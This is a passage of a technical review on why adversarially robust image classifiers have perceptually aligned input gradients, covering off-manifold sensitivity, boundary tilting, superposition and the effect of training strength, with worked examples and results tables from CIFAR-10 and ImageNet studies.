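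The two explanations imply different changes to features that all the classes share. If the three-coordinate example starts at (0, 3, 1), which has unusual grass and lies off the data manifold, following the score leads to (2, 0, 0), the most typical image of the class. Following the log-odds raises the first coordinate indefinitely and leaves the others at 3 and 1. A class-difference gradient should therefore be able to add an object to a plausible starting image but have difficulty turning static into a clean photograph.

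Existing results suggest that robust gradients show class differences more than the whole image. Santurkar and colleagues generated images from a blurry seed fitted to the class, and Mirza and colleagues got far worse images when they started from random noise, though their runs were short. The overlapping solar dishes that Kaur and colleagues generated also look more like accumulated evidence for a class than like a typical member of it.

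A cleaner test would be to train a robust classifier on only two similar dog breeds and run gradient ascent from noise. If its logit gradients approximate the class-conditional score, a whole dog should appear. If they contain only class differences, ascent should produce only the features that distinguish the breeds, such as the ears or coat.

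## Why robust training would suppress sensitivity off the manifold

Robust networks become less sensitive off the data manifold relative to along it, even though the training penalties and attack budgets don't favour any direction. The off-manifold account is incomplete without an explanation for this asymmetry. Srinivas and colleagues suggest two reasons for it, and research on why ordinary networks are fragile suggests others.

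### The loss protects only some directions

The parts of the gradient along and off the manifold are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add. A gradient penalty therefore splits the training objective in two:

E[L(x, y) + λ‖P∇f‖²] + λE‖(I − P)∇f‖²

The training images all lie on the manifold, so the classification loss depends only on the network's outputs there. Those outputs have to change along the manifold to separate the classes, so reducing the network's sensitivity in those directions raises the loss, but reducing it in the orthogonal directions doesn't. Srinivas and colleagues infer that a network should lose accuracy once robust training starts to reduce its sensitivity along the manifold, and they found this on CIFAR-10.

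They caution that the argument may not be exact when the signal manifold differs from the data manifold. The argument also assumes that the two parts of the network's behaviour can be adjusted separately, although the same weights control both.

The argument has a more basic difficulty when each class has its own surface. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, the label never changes along a line. A flexible enough network could keep its output constant on and around each line and change it only in the gap between them. Its gradient at the data would then be zero in every direction, without increasing the classification loss. The argument therefore holds only if the classes meet on the manifold or the network is too smooth to form such flat regions.

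The other argument concerns a linear model f(x) = wᵀx, trained with squared error and a penalty λ‖w‖² (weight decay). Any part of w orthogonal to all the training images increases the penalty without changing a single prediction on them, so the best w has no such part. It is a weighted sum of training images:

w = Σ_i α_i x_i

If the images lie in a flat subspace, so do the weights, and perturbations orthogonal to that subspace don't change the model's output. Srinivas and colleagues add that a coordinate uncorrelated with the label must get zero weight, which is true if the coordinates are independent but not in general. In the two-pixel suppressor example, the wall pixel is uncorrelated with the label but still needs as large a weight as the object pixel.

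### The linear case in three coordinates

In the introduction's three-coordinate example, suppose we fit the log-odds w_a·a + w_b·b + w_c·c to clean data by logistic regression. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_c is proportional to c, which is always 0 in the data, so training never changes w_c. If w_c starts at 3, the trained gradient is (4, 0, 3), and 36% of its squared length is off the manifold. Ordinary training does remove the weight on the distractor b, because b varies in the data and a non-zero w_b would cause errors.

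For a linear model, penalising the gradient of the log-odds is the same as weight decay. Each training step multiplies w_c by a factor slightly below one, and fitting the data never increases it again. The penalty also shrinks w_a, but the classification loss counteracts this.

Adversarial training gives the same result through a different mechanism. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and weights of (4, 0, 3), the attack moves members of class + by (−0.4, 0, −0.3) and members of class − by the opposite amount. The coordinate c is now lower on average for class + than for class −, so a positive w_c increases the loss and training reduces it. Once w_c reaches zero, the attack no longer changes c. The attack then moves the class means in a from ±2 to ±1.5, so the final gradient is (3, 0, 0). Training has reduced sensitivity along the manifold by a quarter and eliminated sensitivity off it.

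Much of this doesn't carry over to deep networks trained on photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 pixel values per image, so the images almost certainly span the whole space, and the linear argument rules out no direction. Photographs do, however, vary little in some directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate that 98 principal components capture 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 capture 95%. In penalised linear regression, the weight on a component with variance S is S/(S + λ) times its unpenalised value. Weight decay therefore shrinks the weights on low-variance components most, but doesn't remove them.

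The tangent space also differs from image to image. A direction that leads off the manifold at one image may be tangent to it at another, so a deep network can't become insensitive to that direction everywhere without losing information.

### Thin directions need steep slopes

Directions with small but non-zero variance suggest a better reason for the asymmetry. If c in the example is instead normal with mean +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and a standard deviation of 0.01, it carries some information about the label. The Bayes-optimal log-odds are then 4a + 200c, and using c lowers the error rate from 2.3% to 1.3%. But the gradient points almost entirely along c, and changing c by 0.05 is enough to flip the prediction at a typical image.

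Adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 reduces the best weight on c from 200 to about 0.06, but the weight on a only from 4 to about 3. The classes differ very little along c, so a classifier needs a steep slope to use that difference, and robust training penalises steep slopes in every direction. This uniform penalty therefore has very unequal effects when the data vary much less in some directions of pixel space than in others.

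This version of the argument doesn't require the data to lie exactly on a manifold or the manifold to be flat, and it still allows a robust classifier to use a wide gap between two class surfaces.

This idea appeared earlier in work on adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples occur when the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. Tilting a linear boundary along a direction in which the data has zero variance changes none of the data's classifications, and tilting it along a low-variance direction changes few. In their example with variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° reclassifies only 0.2% of the data.

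Tanay and Griffin measured the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean. In linear support vector machines, strong regularisation brought the weights close to the difference between the class means, while weak regularisation let the boundary tilt to fit the training data. On MNIST, the weights of a regularised classifier for 3s and 7s looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. The denoising account leads to the same result at high noise, where the posterior gradient becomes a difference between mean images.

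*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, and tests this with small ReLU networks trained on two Gaussian classes in a plane. The ordinary network's boundary tilted along the direction of low variance. Training against a weak attack reduced the tilt, and a stronger attack reduced it further, so that adversarial examples moved towards the other class. This experiment is close to the linear calculation above and provides little evidence about photographs.

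But the tilting account handles the parallel lines better than the tangency account does, because the robust boundary there is simply the untilted one.

### What ordinary training leaves behind in a ReLU network

Melamed and colleagues extended the flat case to a nonlinear network with one hidden layer:

N(x) = Σ_i u_i max(0, w_iᵀx), i = 1, …, m

Each u_i is fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m, and only the w_i are trained, starting as Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d in every entry. The data lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ. Every update to w_i is a linear combination of training images, so the part of w_i orthogonal to the subspace never changes.

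At an image in the subspace, the orthogonal part of the gradient is the sum of these frozen parts over the k active neurons, each multiplied by its u_i. Its mean squared length is kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the neurons are active and the dimensions match the 128-dimensional estimate for CIFAR-10, the typical length is about 0.7. The bound doesn't depend on how long the network trains or how well it classifies.

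Melamed and colleagues also prove that moving along one fixed direction orthogonal to the data can flip the prediction at any point of the subspace, if the sign and size of the move are adjusted to that point. This theorem is much more restrictive because it requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so at the size of CIFAR-10 it covers networks with at most eight hidden neurons. They call the requirement a technical limitation of their proof.

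Starting from smaller weights shrinks the frozen part of the weights in proportion. Weight decay with strength λ and learning rate η multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)^T over T steps. Melamed and colleagues tested three-layer networks on points on a sphere and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Reducing the first layer's initial weights made the networks more robust to attacks orthogonal to the data and to unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed their robustness to attacks within the data subspace. A network can therefore become selectively insensitive off the manifold without adversarial examples or a gradient penalty.

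A short calculation extends the result to adversarial training. Let g be the gradient at an image and g_off its part orthogonal to the subspace. The worst step of length ε moves the image off the subspace, so the frozen weights now receive updates. If the step leaves the same neurons active, one update on this image changes g_off by

−ηsε(k/m) g_off/‖g‖

where s is the steepness of the loss at the attacked image. The update shrinks g_off without turning it, and no clean image pushes back. The linear mechanism therefore works in this nonlinear network too, at least for small steps and flat data. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

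Frozen initial weights probably aren't the main source of off-manifold sensitivity in practical networks. Image classifiers usually train with weight decay and momentum, which would shrink leftover initial weights almost to zero over a typical run, yet these networks are still fragile. Adversarial examples also tend to transfer between networks, even though independently initialised networks would have unrelated leftover weights. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, the gradient's tangent fraction declined as ordinary networks fitted the labels more closely, which suggests that they acquire much of this sensitivity during training. Informative but thin directions would explain all three observations.

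### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a more active mechanism, in which the decision boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold and then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold makes this easier, because a small bend in the boundary then changes the output a lot. Adversarial examples cross the boundary by moving a short distance off the manifold. The perturbations look like noise because a random direction perpendicular to the line between two classes is spread thinly over all the pixels.

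On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary. Once they are deep enough, the shortest way across the boundary is no longer nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so the gradient has a larger component along the manifold. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial examples for robust networks partly resemble the target class. They add that a slightly larger step in the off-manifold direction that worked before adversarial training would still fool the network.

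The dimples would have to be very deep for this to explain perceptually aligned gradients. In the function f = z + h cos(πx/D), x runs along the manifold, z runs perpendicular to it, examples of alternating classes are spaced D apart, and the dimples have depth h. At the examples, the gradient is exactly perpendicular to the manifold, however large h is. Between them, the part of the gradient along the manifold is at most πh/D times the perpendicular part. With a depth of 0.5 and a spacing of 5, the part along the manifold contributes at most 9% of the squared gradient norm. Deeper dimples alone don't make the gradient tangent to the manifold. The perpendicular slope also has to fall, so we still need to explain why robust training reduces it.

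The timing also doesn't fit an initial clinging phase. If the boundary clings to the manifold early in training, the gradient should soon become nearly perpendicular to it, but the tangent fraction rises quickly before it declines. The decline is consistent with the idea that perpendicular slopes help a network fit its labels. Shamir and colleagues demonstrated the two phases directly on a line in a plane and a plane in three dimensions, where the boundary is easy to draw.

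### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Off-manifold sensitivity can't be the whole cause of fragility. According to Salvatore and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Stutz, Hein and Schiele found adversarial examples on the manifold too. Shamir and colleagues say that Stutz and his co-authors regard these as generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on plausible images that lie near correctly classified ones.

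Geometry can make such mistakes hard to avoid. Suppose the data fill the surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of that surface, so every error is on the manifold. Even if the errors are placed as far as possible from a typical point, that point is only about 0.14 radii from the nearest one, while two random points are typically 1.4 radii apart. In 20 dimensions, the distance to the nearest error rises to about 0.7 radii. Natural images of one class seem to have no more than 20 dimensions, so this effect may be weak for photographs.

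The asymmetry cannot explain how a robust classifier corrects on-manifold errors, because suppressing the part of the gradient orthogonal to the manifold would not change them. The classifier has to learn better class boundaries to correct them.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues instead trace the cause to the size of the sets of confident inputs that they sampled by gradient ascent. They call such a set the network's perceptual manifold, and its excess dimension "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the set extends in nearly every direction, any image will be close to it. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d in a D-dimensional cube of images. Each dimension outside the ellipsoid adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image, so these dimensions contribute about 509 when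 d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060.

They measured dimension mainly by the participation ratio

(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

where the λ_j are the variances of the sampled images along their principal components. It equals D if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if there is only one direction of variation. They also used a second estimate based on distances between neighbouring samples.

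| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network's confident inputs | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks' confident inputs | about 250 | about 150 (a lower bound) |
| Natural images of a class | about 10 | 20–24 |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. On CIFAR-10, random images were also further from the confident sets of the more robust networks.

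The sampling method may produce much of the link between robustness and low dimension, because each ascent stops as soon as confidence passes 90%. An ordinary network reaches that level after a tiny change to the input, so its samples stay close to the original noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A robust network's output changes more slowly, so ascent overwrites more of the noise before it stops. A low participation ratio could therefore result from this slower change in output, rather than being the reason for robustness.

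A control experiment supports the same conclusion. For CLIP, a network that matches images with text, the set for a string of random letters had about as high a dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". The 90% confidence threshold also complicates the comparison with natural images, because robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of only 60–70%. Most natural images therefore fall outside the sets whose dimension Salvatore and colleagues measured.

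The most informative result for gradients is that, even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation among the confident inputs aligned with those of natural images only slightly better than chance. Robust training greatly reduced the number of directions without selecting those of natural images. This counts against the idea that robust networks have learned the manifold as a whole.

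### Superposition as a rival source of fragility

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain adversarial fragility without appealing to a data manifold. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works when few features are active at once, because they then interfere little. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and their combined interference can overwhelm the feature under attack.

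They tested this on a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of features, on ImageNet classifiers of varying robustness. More robust networks had lower reconstruction error at the same number of active features. In the last group of layers, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other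 cause. But a robust network might respond to fewer fine details, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if its features overlapped just as much. They acknowledge that they can't manipulate superposition in real networks, so how much it contributes to those networks' vulnerability is unknown.

They don't derive a prediction for input gradients, but their small model implies one. Let v_i be the direction assigned to feature i. When output j is active, its derivative with respect to input i is v_iᵀv_j, so its gradient has a nonzero entry for every feature that overlaps with feature j. If all 100 features have unit length in 20 dimensions, the squared entries of each gradient add up to at least 5 on average. Feature j itself contributes only 1, so unrelated features account for at least 80% of the total across all outputs. If adversarial training reduces the overlap, the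 gradient becomes cleaner, as it does in robust image classifiers.

In this account, an ordinary network's gradient is a sum of many real patterns that together look like noise. Each pattern need not lie off the manifold, but adding hundreds of them to one photograph would almost certainly produce an implausible image. If the noise came from frozen initial weights instead, it would be unrelated to anything the network had learned. To distinguish these two explanations, one could use a sparse autoencoder to split the gradient into features and check whether the apparent noise consists of features that the network uses on other images. However, thin but informative directions could pass the same test, because the network would have learned those as features too.

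## How alignment changes with the strength and kind of training

Every account predicts that a robust network will have better-aligned gradients than an ordinary one, so comparing two such networks can't show which account is right. Their predictions differ more on how alignment should change as robust training gets stronger, and on whether training a network only for aligned gradients should make it robust.

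### A peak at intermediate strength

In CIFAR-10 experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, the similarity between a classifier's gradients and a diffusion model's score rose with the strength of robust training and then fell, whether they used a gradient penalty, Gaussian noise or adversarial training. It also fell on 64-by-64 ImageNet, where they deliberately made the training too strong for some networks. It did not fall on full-size ImageNet, probably because none of the published networks they tested was robust enough for the decline to appear.

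They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity to perturbations | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher off the manifold than along it | High | Not aligned |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower off the manifold than along it | High | Aligned |
| Excessive robustness | Low in both directions | Low | Not aligned |

The middle regime is named after the paper's theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier, and the paper suggests that training shouldn't aim for more robustness than that classifier has. But the regime begins where the two sensitivity curves cross, and at that point about 96% of the squared gradient can still lie off the manifold.

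The methods give similar results partly because, at low strength, they all act much like a gradient penalty. A fourth method that Srinivas and colleagues tried, which penalises E‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖², does too.

Some of the fall in similarity could come from the training procedure. For large values of the two explicit penalties, Srinivas and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the increase in the penalty but still trained for 200 epochs, so the most heavily penalised networks may have been undertrained. They report no such adjustment for noise or adversarial training, where similarity also fell, so undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

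### What stronger training should do

The boundary account ties alignment to distance from the decision boundary, so it doesn't explain why alignment would fall if stronger training increases that distance. But the account concerns the inner product of the gradient with the image, not similarity to a score, and on MNIST that inner product levelled off without falling. Stronger training also doesn't always increase the distance. Halving every logit cuts a penalty on the squared logit gradients to a quarter but leaves the linearised distance unchanged, because the predicted class's lead and its gradient both halve. Testing the account would require plotting gradient–input alignment against measured distance in these same networks.

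The off-manifold account seems to fit better, since gradients are aligned in the regime before sensitivity along the manifold collapses. But a gradient's direction depends only on the relative size of its parts. If sensitivity halves both along and off the manifold, the gradient points the same way and looks the same once scaled for display. For the tangent share to fall, sensitivity along the manifold has to fall faster than sensitivity off it. Suppose off-manifold sensitivity on CIFAR-10 is 0.3 times on-manifold sensitivity, which puts 67% of the squared gradient off the manifold. If only on-manifold sensitivity then halves, the off-manifold share rises to 89%. The gradient might also stay in the tangent space and turn towards coarser features, which the off-manifold account doesn't address.

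Pang and colleagues predict a turning point where the robust error falls below C, the amount by which the true label distribution varies within the perturbation ball. In their one-dimensional demonstration, they vary the length of training, not the attack budget. When they trained with the KL divergence, the self-consistent error began to rise once the robust error fell to roughly the KL version of C, which was earlier than their general bound requires.

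Raising the budget changes both C and the robust error. With two classes and small perturbations, both are proportional to the budget if the error on unperturbed images is negligible. The turning point then comes where the network's gradient has the same average length as the true one, whatever the budget. Beyond that point the gradient is too short, but it may still point in the right direction. The similarity measure of Srinivas and colleagues ignores length, so it could fail to show this turning point.

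The excessively robust CIFAR-10 networks probably hadn't passed it anyway, at least for small perturbations. Their accuracy had dropped steeply, so their robust error was large, whereas C is close to zero if labels are nearly certain around each photograph. But if the perturbation budget is so large that the ball around a cat contains pictures of dogs, C can approach its maximum of 2 (in ℓ1 distance). A network that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a robust error of 1.8. It therefore scores better on the standard adversarial objective than a classifier that follows the true labels, and its gradient is zero everywhere.

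The off-manifold and true-label accounts are hard to tell apart when the true label probabilities change only along the manifold. On both accounts, the right sensitivity along the manifold is then the slope of those probabilities, and a network whose sensitivity falls below that slope is excessively robust. The accounts differ in the earlier example of two parallel lines, where the label changes only across the gap. On the off-manifold account, reducing sensitivity across the gap is an improvement at every training strength, while on the true-label account it is a loss once the network's slope falls below the true one.

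### A peak that depends on the reference

The position of the peak may also depend on the score used for comparison, which Srinivas and colleagues took at a single noise level for each dataset. In a constructed example, let two classes differ in a coarse feature, with means of ±1 and variance 1, and in a fine feature, with means of ±0.1 and variance 0.01. After training on noise of variance s², the gradient of the Bayes-optimal log-odds is

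(2/(1 + s²), 0.2/(0.01 + s²))

More noise shifts the gradient from the fine feature to the coarse one. The table gives the gradient's cosine similarity with the ideal gradient at two fixed reference levels.

| Noise in training (standard deviation) | Reference at 0.1 | Reference at 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.521 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 0.314 | 0.948 |

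Similarity rises, peaks and falls in both columns, although every classifier in the table is optimal for its own noise. The peak marks only the point where the training noise matches the reference noise. This example uses posterior gradients, but the class-conditional score also shifts towards coarse features as noise grows. If computing the diffusion score at a higher noise level moved the CIFAR-10 peak towards stronger training, the peak would be a poor guide to how much robustness is too much. Matching noise levels wouldn't explain the loss of accuracy, though, which suggests that extremely strong training really harms the classifier.

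### Aligned gradients in weakly robust networks

Gradients become perceptually aligned at training strengths well below those needed to make a network robust by the usual standard. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 per pixel value, then attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

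| Training budget | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

Even at the smallest budget, the gradients lined up well with the image. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran a much larger attack (32/255), the altered images often resembled another class, with a cat becoming a dog or a frog becoming a deer. The same attack on the ordinary network produced noise. They judged all of this by eye, so the gradients may well have kept improving at higher budgets without their noticing.

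This seems to contradict the regimes of Srinivas and colleagues, in which weakly robust networks have unaligned gradients, but mostly because the two groups use "weakly robust" differently. Aggarwal and colleagues mean low accuracy under a strong attack, while the regimes depend on relative sensitivity off and along the manifold. A network trained at 1/255 could have low accuracy under attack and still be in the Bayes-aligned regime.

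The boundary account has difficulty explaining this result. The 4/255 attack fooled the network trained at 1/255 on about two-thirds of test images. No such perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is longer than 0.87 in Euclidean distance, so the boundary is at most 0.87 away from those images. By the earlier calculation for networks without biases, the minimum cosine between gradient and image required by that distance is at most about 1.7 times the chance level, far too small to make a gradient legible.

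Aggarwal and colleagues also found that moderate training was best for some practical uses. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers classified 54.0% of MNIST digits correctly after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised this to between 75.7% and 77.3% at budgets up to 4/255, but only to 69.3% at 8/255. Training on noise gave a similar pattern, with 58.2% at the strongest setting. In another test, they used heatmaps to locate birds in photographs. The ordinary network located 60.4% of the birds, and adversarially trained ones located 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9% as the budget rose from 0.5 to 2. A correct box counted even if the network named the wrong species. These results fit the idea that alignment peaks at moderate training strength, but they measure how useful the networks are, not what their input gradients look like.

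There is little more recent evidence on strength. Smith and colleagues attacked networks to recover private images and observed that the more robust ones generally had more recognisable structure in their gradients. They offer this as an illustration and don't report a peak. The networks also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength.

### Training the gradients directly

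To find out whether alignment can cause robustness, one has to change the gradients without robust training. Ganz and colleagues did this by training on clean images with the loss

L(x, y) + λ Σ_t [1 − cos(∇z_t(x), g(x, t))]

where g(x, t) is a target gradient for class t at image x. The cosine ignores length, so the loss doesn't directly penalise long gradients, which would by itself make a network more robust.

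Ganz and colleagues use three targets of the form r_t − x, which point from the image x towards a representative r_t of class t. The representative is an arbitrary training image of the class, the class mean, or the image nearest to x in a sample from the class. The remaining target is a diffusion model's class-conditional score minus its unconditional score, at an intermediate noise level. By Bayes' rule, this difference estimates the ideal posterior gradient for noisy images. They assume it is also suitable for clean images.

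They first tried the method on points along a straight line in a plane, in clusters that alternate between two classes, so every nearest-neighbour target lies along the line. An ordinary network classified all the test points correctly, but an attack of length 15 reduced its accuracy to zero. With aligned gradients, accuracy under that attack was 75.5%. This is close to a direct test of one half of the off-manifold account, because making the gradient tangent to the data removes first-order sensitivity to movement off the line. A boundary midway between neighbouring clusters would be about 22 units from their centres, so an ideal classifier would have lost almost no accuracy. Tangency at the data points evidently doesn't fully control the network's output 15 units away.

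They evaluated ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, using a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and a per-pixel budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Target: class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
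| Target: diffusion scores | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel budget | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Raising λ made large targeted attacks produce more recognisable changes and made the networks more robust. Ganz and colleagues report no peak, but they compared only a few values of λ and judged the images by eye.

The robustness appears to be real. Unlike JARN, these networks kept much of their accuracy under AutoAttack, which misleading gradients alone would not defeat because it includes an attack that uses no gradients. The network with diffusion targets also did better than one adversarially trained with a Euclidean budget on five of seven further tests, including blurring (51.54% against 28.03%) and loss of contrast (44.71% against 20.02%). Ganz and colleagues don't report an attack designed against their method, which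 would be a stricter check.

Changing the gradients therefore changes robustness, but the effect may not depend on their perceptual content. One arbitrary image per class worked about as well as the class mean. When r_t is fixed, r_t − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r_t‖², a very smooth function, so training towards it discourages the rapid variation that makes ordinary networks fragile. Targets with no recognisable content might do the same. One could test this by using a fixed pattern of blurred noise as each class's representative. If the networks became about as robust as those trained with real images, smoothness would be the more likely cause.

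The better results with diffusion targets suggest that the content of the alignment training matters too. The difference was largest for a vision transformer, which kept 61.02% accuracy under the Euclidean attack with diffusion targets, but between 13.73% and 15.47% with the simpler ones. However, Ganz and colleagues chose the best λ for each target, which for the transformer was 3 with diffusion targets and 0.1 with the others, so the strength of the alignment training differed too.

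Diffusion targets also introduce some robust training indirectly. Ganz and colleagues reject gradients from an adversarially trained teacher because the teacher's robustness could pass to the student. A diffusion model has learned from noisy images, and its scores describe how an ideal classifier would behave on them, so the same objection applies less strongly. The objection doesn't apply to the simpler targets, which still raised ResNet-18's accuracy under the Euclidean attack from zero to more than 40%.
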